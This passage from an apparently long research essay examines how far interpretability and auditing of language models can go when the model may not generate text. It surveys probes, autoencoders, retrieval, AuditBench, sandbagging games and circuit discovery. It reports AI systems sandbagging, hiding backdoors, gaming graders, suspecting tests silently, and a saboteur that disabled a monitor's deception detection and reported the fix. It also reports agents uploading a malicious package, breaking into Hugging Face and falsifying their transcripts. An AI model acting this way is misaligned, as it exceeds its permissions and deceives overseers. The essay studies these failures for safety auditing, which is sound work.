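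A recent graph of this kind comes from Claude Opus 4.6. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated a conversation in which the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the question, before the tool ran. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to the tool's output, but more strongly to this early result.

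Claude had written that conversation itself. A researcher barred from generating text with the model could type out the same exchange, compare the model's probabilities for the two answers, and draw the graph from that comparison.

### Subtracting activations

The difference between two versions' activations can yield words, while the difference between their weights yields only unlabeled directions. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow data. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned to give bad advice on subjects such as medicine or investing, six had been trained to conceal a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

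Minder and colleagues ran each model and its original over 10,000 samples of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At each of the first five positions j, they took the average difference between the middle-layer activations h:

δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (h_tuned(i, j) − h_base(i, j))

with N = 10,000 samples. They then translated the averages into tokens with the logit lens and with a second tool, Patchscope. Patchscope feeds the model a prompt in which words simply repeat, puts the difference in place of the last word, and records what the model expects next. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

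The steps described so far comply with the ban, but Minder and colleagues also added the differences to the activations while the models wrote, which would break it. This produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. Their main result comes from a GPT-5 agent that had both the token lists and samples of this text, and could also chat with the models. It did more than twice as well as chat-only agents at naming the broad aim of the fine-tuning, and over 30 times better on specific details. It is unclear how well the agent would have done with only the token lists.

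Running a fine-tuned model on unrelated text can reveal a lot about its fine-tuning, but the trace that makes this possible seems to be a side effect of monotonous training data. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace, the models got worse at the fine-tuning material and better at everything else. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data also mostly removed it. A developer could use the method to check a small, specialised fine-tune, but the trace may be faint or missing in a leading model, which goes through much broader training after pretraining.

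### Measuring an intervention without letting the model write

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way, and researchers normally judge it by reading what the model then writes. They can often judge it from probabilities instead. A fixed-text run gives the probability of any answer the researcher has written in advance:

log P(answer) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens)

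If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.1. The researcher then steers the model, runs the same text again and checks whether this probability has changed.

Multiple-choice questions make this easy because the answer is one letter. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, all of which it answered correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They traced the drop to an interaction between harm-detecting features and a refusal feature, which makes certain attention heads attend less to the correct option. Turning down the refusal feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%. Anyone could repeat the experiment under the ban by reading the probabilities of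 "A" and "B".

The method works less well when the intervention changes a plan. When Claude Opus 4.6 is asked to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it settles on "rabbit" before it starts the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered it toward "mouse" at the line break. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line on "rabbit" and mostly ended it on "mouse" or "house". It also changed the words before the rhyme, so that "a starving rabbit" became "a ferocious mouse". A researcher under the ban could supply the line up to "starving" and compare the probabilities of "rabbit" and "mouse", but those words were chosen to lead to "rabbit", so the comparison might miss a plan to end on "mouse".

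### When a second model does the writing

Lists of tokens and features take a lot of work to interpret, so several groups have trained language models to describe activations in sentences. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) built a dataset that pairs activations with questions and answers about them, then fine-tuned a decoder model on it. Activation oracles are a later, more general version. An oracle receives an activation in place of a word, followed by a question, and writes an answer.

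Natural-language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, can be trained without example answers. One network, the verbalizer, describes an activation h in up to about 500 tokens. Another, the reconstructor, uses only that description to produce an estimate ĥ of the activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for a small error ‖h − ĥ‖². The trained pairs score between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means a perfect copy.

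The descriptions are easy to read but partly false. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they describe the general theme rather than details, or when they recur over several neighbouring tokens.

The natural reading of the ban covers both the verbalizer and activation oracles. The model under study only reads, but the verbalizer starts out as a copy of that model and writes an enormous number of descriptions during training. Activation oracles usually start from the same base model too. A developer who is afraid of what a model might write has little reason to trust a lightly retrained copy of it.

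Oracles and reconstructors can both be used under the fixed-text restriction. An oracle can answer a yes-or-no question without generating text if the researcher compares its scores for "Yes" and "No". A reconstructor reads text and outputs an activation, so it doesn't generate text either. Researchers could train a reconstructor on summaries written by another model and use it to test their own descriptions, although nobody seems to have tried this as a method in its own right.

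A developer could also build the reader from an earlier, less worrying snapshot, which might know less. Anthropic's readers typically start from early snapshots of Claude models and seem to transfer to related versions, though Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not study this carefully. In one of their tests, the model under study had learned to exploit flaws in the system that graded it, partly from a made-up Oxford paper describing those flaws. A verbalizer built from that model sometimes named the Oxford study, even though the verbalizer's training texts never mentioned it. The knowledge came with the copied weights, and a safer starting snapshot would probably have lacked it.

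### Searching instead of training

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, asked whether trained readers find anything that a search through a similar body of text would not. Their method, HARP, keeps to the ban without any special arrangements. They ran Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, over about 3,900 documents and stored 26 million activations, each with a snippet of the text around it. An agent built on a different language model, GPT-4o-mini, then gets an unfamiliar activation without the text it came from. It looks up the most similar stored activations, reads their snippets and guesses a common theme, such as music. It averages those activations into a direction u of length 1 and removes that direction from the target a:

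a′ = a − (a · u) u

The agent then searches again with what remains, and may find a second theme, such as radio charts, that the first had obscured. Searching the stored collection sends nothing to Gemma. The agent can also write new sentences and run them through Gemma as fixed text, but a ban on adaptive querying would prevent this.

On two sets of passages, HARP covered more of the main concepts than an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. Its other results on reading activations follow.

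| Task | HARP | Activation oracle | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a given concept (AUROC) | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 |
| The same, against closely related text only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 |
| Find a secret word the model hides | 73% | 80% | 51% |
| Tell which gender the model assumes the user has | 94% | 91% | 72% |

The abstract of *Retrieval is Enough* counts secret-finding among HARP's wins, but the oracle does better on secret words. HARP still reached most of the oracle's accuracy with only one search per secret. A developer who has ruled out text generation can therefore use HARP, which clearly complies, and lose little accuracy on these tasks. However, the tasks suit HARP because every test had a short answer. HARP adds, subtracts and averages activations, so it cannot follow a computation over several layers.

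### The case against sparse autoencoders

The sparse autoencoder does worst in every row of that table, and the first row is the strongest evidence against it. The benchmark defined each concept by the label of a feature in a public sparse autoencoder, and the test used that same feature to detect the concept. The feature still did much worse than a direction built from 25 pairs of sentences, so its label was a poor description of what it responded to.

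Other evidence supports this. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite findings that simple probes match or beat sparse-autoencoder features on practical tasks, and that different autoencoders don't converge on one true set of features. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audits, access to a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had published its own negative results, stopped aiming to fully reverse-engineer models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new approach as working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress by experiment.

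Features also depend on the texts used to find them. An earlier audit of a model with the same hidden aim succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the made-up documents that had shaped the aim, and failed when it did not. HARP has the same weakness and did badly on summaries of US bills until Balasubramanian and Feizi added some legal documents to the collection. That fix only required running the model over a few more texts, whereas an autoencoder needs retraining. The problem is worst for the models this kind of study is meant for, since ordinary text may contain few examples of whatever makes them dangerous.

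Defenders of features can reply that most of these comparisons favour probes because the researchers already know which property they want. In their view, a probe is the right tool in that case, while features are useful when researchers don't know what to look for or want to trace how one thing leads to another. Goel and colleagues used dictionary features, from a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to find the single refusal feature behind the wrong answers, and the graph of the arithmetic problem also consists of features. HARP can't find unknown properties or trace these connections. Balasubramanian and Feizi regard their results as a lower bound on retrieval, not an upper limit for trained methods.

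Autoencoders are also simple enough to run on every token, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think they are less able than a verbalizer to invent things. Anthropic is still working on them. In June, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented a new "turn-averaged" version in *Circuits Updates*. On this evidence, a team under the ban should use probes or retrieval to find out what a model represents, and reserve autoencoder features for working out how it gets from one step to the next.

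### Replaying what the model has already written

A transformer's activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point, so researchers can feed a finished transcript back into the model and recover essentially the same activations it had while writing. This is the best way around the ban because it lets researchers study the model's own behaviour, including long stretches of reasoning, without generating new text. However, the model must have written the transcript before the ban began.

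Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used recorded transcripts to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each of its responses and looked for mentions of an evaluation in the verbalizer's descriptions. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote down the suspicion. It also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from real coding work, both about designing evaluations. In a scenario that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the method detected it, probably because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant sentences.

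Anthropic did something similar for its alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while insisting in its reasoning that its whole environment was simulated.

Anthropic's researchers used two tools to look for unspoken doubt when the model called its environment simulated. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. It detected words of uncertainty, such as "probably", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated and at 8.2% in comparable sentences. The second tool, a natural-language autoencoder, gave a signal that the environment was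 real in 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called it a simulation. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own. Only the template lens would be available under the ban, and its signal is small.

In the same assessment, Anthropic's researchers also interrupted the transcripts with questions and let the model continue from edited versions. Both methods require the model to write, which replay does not allow. The researchers place the most trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, partly because researchers have more experience with them. Yes-or-no questions would still be possible, since the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" are enough. But Anthropic found that the answers depended on how the researchers phrased the question, and a one-word answer would not explain why.

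Replaying a transcript requires access to the model that produced it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the independent evaluator METR later received about 1,300 transcripts. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) points out that METR could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The transcripts must also be genuine. These agents had researched how to fake or delete theirs, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Replaying an altered passage would produce activations for words that the model never wrote at that point, and researchers could not detect the alteration from those activations.

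### Texts that nobody supplied

Running a model on fixed text won't reveal a behaviour that none of the text triggers. A team could run one of the poisoned models that Astra examined on a million documents that lack the trigger word and find nothing unusual in its predictions. Minder and colleagues' method is a partial exception because it detects traces of fine-tuning even when the model runs on unrelated text, but it requires the original model for comparison and only applies if the fine-tuning was narrow.

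Better tools do not solve this, because the team lacks the right inputs. Even though Mythos 5 could write freely in Anthropic's pre-release tests, those tests did not predict what it would do. Nobody had tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. A team restricted to fixed text would have had to imagine that situation and also write hundreds of the model's actions in words the model could plausibly have used.

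Long reasoning is also hard to analyze, even when a transcript exists. Henry quotes Nanda, Smith and colleagues, who wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with complex environments and long chains of thought. Part of the difficulty is the computation required. Describing every token with a natural-language autoencoder becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and each of Anthropic's incident runs lasted at least ten hours.

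A replay also can't show whether a model's behavior was a fluke. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens on whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. A replay provides the activations at every one of those tokens, but only for that one attempt. To find out how often the model would make the same mistake, Anthropic had to let it reason through the question again many times. It made the mistake in 75% of those attempts.

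## What is lost when the model may not write

Anthropic could measure that 75% only because its researchers were allowed to let the model write. It is hard to judge from real incidents how much this permission helps in general, because nobody knows what an investigation missed. Researchers therefore plant faults in models, as Olah's team did in its game, and ask people or programs to find them.

### AuditBench

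Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain settings. One makes a model give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else, and another tilts its policy discussions slightly towards Russia's interests.

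Half the models learned their behaviour from made-up documents describing it, and half from sample conversations demonstrating it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained every model not to admit to its behaviour, using a weaker method on half of each group and a stronger one on the rest.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in doing so could set the model's standing instructions and ask follow-up questions. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if one of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times in each of 13 configurations: chat alone, or chat plus one of 12 tools.

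Seven of the tools use only text. One is prefilling, in which the agent writes the first words of the model's reply. Two others have the model write the user's next message or continue raw text outside any conversation. Each of these three has a batch version, in which another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and the agent gets all the results at once. The seventh supplies transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program. The other five tools use the model's internals: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering.

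| Configuration | Success, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and batch text continuation | 58.0% |
| Chat and batch user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and one of these three without batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Running the methods in batches improved results. When the agent had to choose to use the same methods by hand, it often didn't, and it never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that was available. Batch text continuation worked best on models trained on documents, succeeding in more than 80% of runs.

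Internal tools helped on only one of the four groups. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, chat alone succeeded in 40.2% of runs, and adding one of the five internal tools raised this to 46.9% on average. On conversation-trained models with the weaker training, success stayed at about 34%. On both groups with the stronger training, internal tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. An extra tool can lead an agent to waste effort. For example, models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

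These figures are of little use for judging the effect of a ban on text generation, because all 13 configurations included chat. They measure what internal tools add to a conversation, not what the tools can find without one. The ban would also rule out the activation oracle and steering as the agent used it, since both rely on generated text. That leaves the sparse autoencoder and the logit lens, which gave little benefit on any group.

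Conversation seems to have mattered even when an internal tool improved the results. Some of the models express scepticism about AI regulation whenever a specific law comes up. On one such model, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, because the list of active features included AI governance and criticism of government. But the features only gave the agent a topic, and it then questioned the model about AI policy until the bias showed. A team under the ban would have had the same hint, and could have followed it up only by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to supportive and sceptical sentences the team had written.

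Sheshadri and colleagues ran a quick check of each tool without chat, in which a language model guessed the behaviour directly from the tool's output. They built the check to speed up tool design, and for the tools that read activations it used a single prompt, "What is your goal?" A serious fixed-text study would use thousands of documents. The internal tools may also have performed poorly partly because the agent used their output poorly. For a model that cheats at programming tests, the autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles.

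Newer tools do better on the same models but also depend on text. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours. A model with these weights attached describes its own behaviour when asked. An agent with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best internal tool in the same comparison. *WaXup* (2026) refines the method so that training can run for longer without overfitting.

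*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a better way of steering models towards honesty. On document-trained models, agents using it found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Using a model's internals can therefore help a great deal. Researchers can compute the honesty direction by running the model on fixed text, but the agents' evidence came from what the steered model wrote.

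### Finding a hidden behaviour without any writing

A more direct test of internals on their own appeared in September 2026. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and train the clean model to reproduce its activations. Since those prompts almost certainly miss the rare situation that sets off a hidden behaviour, the clean model learns everything about the suspect except that behaviour. They then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt x by how far apart the activations h are, summed over the layers l:

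s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(clean, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖

A high score marks a prompt on which the suspect computes something that its ordinary behaviour doesn't explain. Neither model writes anything.

The test pool had 518 groups of ten prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues judged the resulting ranking on a scale where 1 means the groups closest to the hidden trigger all come first. Across eight models with planted triggers, the rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, while random orderings averaged between 0.17 and 0.31. The ranked prompts don't need to include the trigger itself. For example, one model misbehaved only when users gushed about Harry Potter, but its scores also rose on related prompts about the books.

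That result is better than one would expect from AuditBench, though the two are hard to compare. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. Their method also identifies only where to look, without describing what the model does there, whereas an AuditBench agent has to name the behaviour.

### What human investigators managed

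In an earlier game, Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a version of Claude. Its researchers had trained the model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in training, at the expense of what people want, and to hide this. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the model had learned of 52 made-up quirks of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, whether or not it belongs there. Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could use the model only through an API, and failed despite extensive efforts.

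This shows that conversation alone wasn't enough. It isn't a clear victory for interpretability, as people sometimes read it, because the three winning teams could also let the model write and had the training data. When Anthropic later gave an AI agent the same task, it won 13% of the time working alone and 42% when many agents pooled their findings. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* names interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning as the two keys to winning. Searching the data sends nothing to the model, so none of the restrictions would prevent it. A developer studying its own model would normally have that data.

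One text method did get past the concealment in the original game. When asked to write the user's side of the conversation, the model sometimes revealed its aim, because its training in secrecy had covered only the assistant's side. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B with broader concealment, and the method then revealed almost nothing. They did find a single autoencoder feature that was active when the new model indulged the graders, for instance by adding needless decimal places or recommending films. They found it by running the model over prompts from its training data, which a ban on writing would allow. But the feature also responds to chemistry and technology, and they ran no game with the new model, so it is unclear whether an investigator would have picked it out.

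The most discouraging result for text comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025). A model sandbags when it hides what it can do by performing below its ability on a test. The researchers split into a red team, which prepared five models, and a blue team, which had to say which ones were sandbagging. Two of the five were sandbagging. The other three were harmless, but two had distracting habits, such as switching languages in the middle of their reasoning, and the third was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing.

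In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It was over 90% sure that each of the harmless models was sandbagging, and it named one of the real sandbaggers as the only model fit for use. In a second phase, the team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

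In this exercise, the models' text was misleading. The sandbaggers' wrong answers looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model, while odd habits made two harmless models look like sandbaggers. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks, but they also reacted to a harmless model's habit of using double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the exercise with two partners, still considers internal methods significantly more promising than text-based ones. But deception probes look for signs of deception in a model's answers, so under the ban researchers could only run them on answers the model wrote earlier.

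Training worked best. A single correct worked example restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, although it sometimes improved the harmless models too, which raised false alarms. Training on an example that someone else wrote involves no text generation, so a team under the ban could do it and then check whether the probabilities of correct answers jump. This should catch the model that held back on many kinds of test. The other model held back only in hacking exercises that required software tools, and those exercises can't be run without text generation.

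### Which tests still work

| Test | Nearest fixed-text version | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam | Compare the probabilities of the options | The benefit of working the answer out in writing |
| Question with a known short answer | Probability of that answer | Correct answers in other words |
| Long reasoning problem | Probability of the final answer, with no working or with somebody else's | Whether the model can find the solution itself |
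| Agent task | Probability of each step in a recorded success | Other routes, and recovery from the model's own mistakes |
| Persuasion test | None | The model's arguments, and so the whole test |
| Reading the model's reasoning | Replay of old transcripts | All new reasoning |

For the last four rows, the fixed-text version measures something else or doesn't exist. An agent that takes a wrong turn at step 3 faces a different step 4, which a recording of a successful run doesn't contain. The multiple-choice exam seems less affected, but its result still depends on how the test is set up.

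One method scores each option separately, as a continuation of the question. Suppose the first answer is a single token with a probability of 0.2, and the second has three tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, or 0.125 for the whole answer. By total probability the first answer wins. By the average per token the second wins, with 0.5 against 0.2. A further variant asks how much the question raised each answer's probability:

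score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer)

If the first answer is a common word with a probability of 0.1 even without the question, the question has only doubled its probability. If the second answer had a probability of 0.001 without the question, the question has multiplied it by 125, so the second answer again ranks higher.

Another method lists the options as A, B and so on, and compares the probabilities of the letters. The order of the list can then affect the answer. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) therefore uses all three variants of separate scoring and runs the lettered lists forwards and backwards. An older comparison, *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024), found that a model's choices were not robust to the method used to determine them. It covered five methods,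 including letting the model write freely and classifying the answers by hand.

The evidence on whether such scores predict what a model can do when it writes is thin and partly old, and it suggests that they can both overstate and understate ability. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models can often answer popular benchmark questions from the options alone, without seeing the question. On two hard exams, multiple-choice results agreed poorly with human grading. Having the model write an answer and a second model compare it with the correct one worked better, but the ban rules out this method. Scoring each option separately removes part of the problem of answering from the options alone, since the model never sees the alternatives, and subtracting log P(answer) removes a bit more.

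Underestimating a model's ability matters more when the model is dangerous. In *A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2023), Google's PaLM 2 models drew logical conclusions far more accurately when they wrote out their reasoning than when researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to the possible conclusions. Those models are three years old, and newer ones can do more without writing. Still, a model that looks harmless on a probability-scored chemistry exam might do much better with a few thousand tokens to reason. Developers who restrict a model this way should not treat its score as the upper limit of its ability.

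Reading probabilities does have an advantage over sampling when a dangerous answer is rare. If a model gives that answer 2% of the time, evaluators who sample will see it about once in 50 attempts, whereas one fixed-text run over the answer shows the 2% directly. Charnock and colleagues make the general point that probabilities let evaluators estimate performance without relying on samples. Fixed-text runs also take little compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) notes that a multiple-choice item needs only one forward pass per option. But evaluators have to think of the dangerous answer before they can measure its probability.

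### Losing the written reasoning

A written chain of thought provides evidence that exam scores cannot replace. Charnock and colleagues point out that it helps evaluators distinguish refusal or deliberate underperformance from inability. It can also expose a motive behind good behaviour.

For example, in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. In one test, an employee pressed a saboteur to release another AI model without authorisation. The saboteur correctly refused, so anyone judging only the action would have passed it. In its reasoning, however, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, asked whether the request was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it more freedom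 for real sabotage later.

A team under the ban would have to look for that motive in activations, using the same probes that made errors on double negatives. The loss may be smaller for the newest models, which do more of their thinking without writing it down. Taylor and colleagues' game doesn't show how large the loss is, because their red team directly trained the sandbaggers to underperform. Those models had no need to reason about underperforming, so reading their reasoning was unlikely to help. A model that arrives at sandbagging through its own reasoning might be easier to catch by reading what it writes, or harder if it adapts to the investigation.

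### If the model knows it is a test

Most auditing today relies on testing what models write, and this can work well. In the saboteur game, Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts of the five models, and a human auditor with two hours to examine the results identified all five correctly. One of the saboteurs, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, had switched off the monitor's detection of deceptive behaviour and reported the problem fixed. Fixed-text runs provide no evidence as convincing as this. The top configurations in AuditBench also rely on what the model writes. On this view, a ban on writing removes the best auditing tool and leaves methods that have rarely worked alone.

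Critics reply that all this holds only while models behave the same way in tests as elsewhere. Treutlein and colleagues list this among their limitations, since a saboteur that noticed the test could behave well until it was over. Tests may not be hard to notice. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well Petri's transcripts pass for real use. Their "realism win rate" was 4.6%, and it rose to 32.8% once the auditing program had real system prompts, tools and code to work with. The extra realism made no significant difference to how often the models cheated, so those models were probably not yet behaving better in tests, though a more capable model might.

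Critics who expect text to become less reliable as evidence are probably right, and a model too dangerous to be allowed to write is more likely than most to recognise a test. A clean transcript from such a model would be weak evidence of safety, but an incriminating one would still be strong evidence of a problem, and the ban rules out both. Methods that examine internals may also fail where text does. On AuditBench's hardest group, the conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

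A simple experiment could reduce much of this uncertainty. AuditBench's models and agent are public, so someone could stop the agent from chatting with the models, still let it run any text through them, and count how many of the 14 behaviours it finds.

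## Fixing every question in advance

The agent in that experiment would still pick each text after seeing the effect of the last one. AuditBench's agents do the same, even with batch tools, because they read each batch of results before deciding what to ask next. A ban on adaptive querying rules this out, because reviewers must approve the whole list of runs in advance. How much researchers lose depends on the problem, and they lose nothing on the simplest one.

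### One culprit or many

Suppose that one of a model's 1,024 attention heads causes a wrong answer, and that patching a group of heads changes the answer exactly when the group includes that head. A researcher who may choose each test after seeing the earlier results first patches half of the heads. If the answer changes, the head is in that half, and otherwise it is in the other. She then splits the remaining 512 in the same way, and after 10 tests in total only one head is left.

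She could also have written down 10 tests beforehand. She numbers the heads from 0 to 1,023 and writes each number with ten binary digits. Test 1 patches every head whose first digit is 1, test 2 patches every head whose second digit is 1, and so on. If head 613 is responsible, which is 1001100101 in binary, then only tests 1, 4, 5, 8 and 10 change the answer, and that pattern gives her the head's number.

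With two culprits this code fails. Heads 1 and 2 together set off the last two tests, which is exactly the result that head 3 would give alone. A fixed design that can always tell up to d culprits apart has to be much larger. According to *Constraining the Number of Positive Responses* (2016), adaptive methods need on the order of d log(n/d) tests for n components, while any fixed design needs at least on the order of d² log n / log d. *On a Hypergraph Approach to Multistage Group Testing Problems* (2016) gives formulas with constants. By these, finding 100 culprits among a million components takes roughly 2,000 tests if each may depend on the last, and at least 14,000 or so if none may. (The formulas are exact only in the limit of very many components.)

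Most of this gap comes from requiring that the design never fail. A random design that may occasionally fail can come much closer to the adaptive count.

### Where networks break the rules

All these counts assume that a test comes out positive exactly when the group contains a responsible component. This assumption often fails because parts of a network can back each other up. For example, among eight heads numbered 0 to 7, heads 5 and 6 (101 and 110 in binary) might hold the same information, so that the answer changes only if both are patched. The test for the first digit patches both and changes the answer. The other two tests each patch only one of them, so the answer stays the same. The results are therefore 100, and the design wrongly identifies head 4.

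Halving goes wrong here too, and ends at head 7. But a researcher who is allowed to adapt the questions can then patch head 7 alone, see that nothing happens, and start looking for a pair. A researcher with a fixed list must have included that check in advance.

Effects can also cancel. If one head raises a score by 2 and another lowers it by 2, a group containing both seems to have no effect. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways of patching groups, all of which assume that the effects of a group's members roughly add up. One method, which suits a fixed list, patches many random subsets and scores each component by the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't.

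Some fixed designs can find pairs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) draws random masks, records the model's output under each one, fits decision trees to the saved results, and reads off which combinations matter. If each mask patches half the heads at random, about a quarter of the masks patch both head 5 and head 6, so the pair shows up in the data. On attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, this method could remove more heads than one that scores each head separately. It relies on important large combinations containing important smaller ones. That mostly held in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked it, but those tasks involved masking parts of the input rather than heads.

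### Finding a circuit

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that carries out one task inside a model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote a program called ACDC that finds circuits by testing one connection after another. Researchers supply prompts that show the behaviour, contrast prompts that don't, and a threshold. The program then works as follows:

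1. It starts at the model's output with every connection in place.
2. It takes one incoming connection and replaces what flows along it with the value from the contrast prompt.
3. It measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved away from those of the intact model.
4. If the change adds less than the threshold, it removes the connection for good. Otherwise it restores it.
5. It moves on to the next connection, working back towards the input.

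ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model has to complete a year with a later one. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Step 4 makes ACDC adaptive, since every test runs on a model that earlier results have pruned. This helps it detect redundant connections. When ACDC tests the first of two redundant connections, the output doesn't change, so ACDC removes it. When it tests the second, the backup is gone and the output changes, so ACDC keeps the connection. If a fixed list of tests removed each connection alone, neither would appear to matter. However, the circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order of testing, which Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their experiments.

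The ban rules ACDC out, since it also covers automated searches. Attribution patching complies. It estimates the effect of every connection at once from a gradient:

estimated effect = (e_contrast − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

Here e is the activation that flows along the connection, and L is a score such as the gap between two candidate answers. If the activation is 2 on the original prompt and 5 on the contrast prompt, and the gradient is 0.4, the estimated effect is (5 − 2) × 0.4 = 1.2. The true effect might be only 0.5, because the gradient is the slope at 2 and the curve may flatten between 2 and 5.

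Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many connections there are. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a single prompt on GPT-2 Large takes about five hours with ACDC and under ten seconds with attribution patching.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* that the shortcut, though approximate, matched the known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. On the one task where they checked the individual estimates, these explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. A ranking of connections can be mostly right despite large errors in the individual estimates, at least when the important connections stand out clearly.

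### What the newer benchmarks say

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tested circuit-finding methods on several models and tasks. Its score measures how far a circuit's behaviour differs from the full model's, averaged over many circuit sizes, so 0 is best. In the naming task, John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply "Mary".

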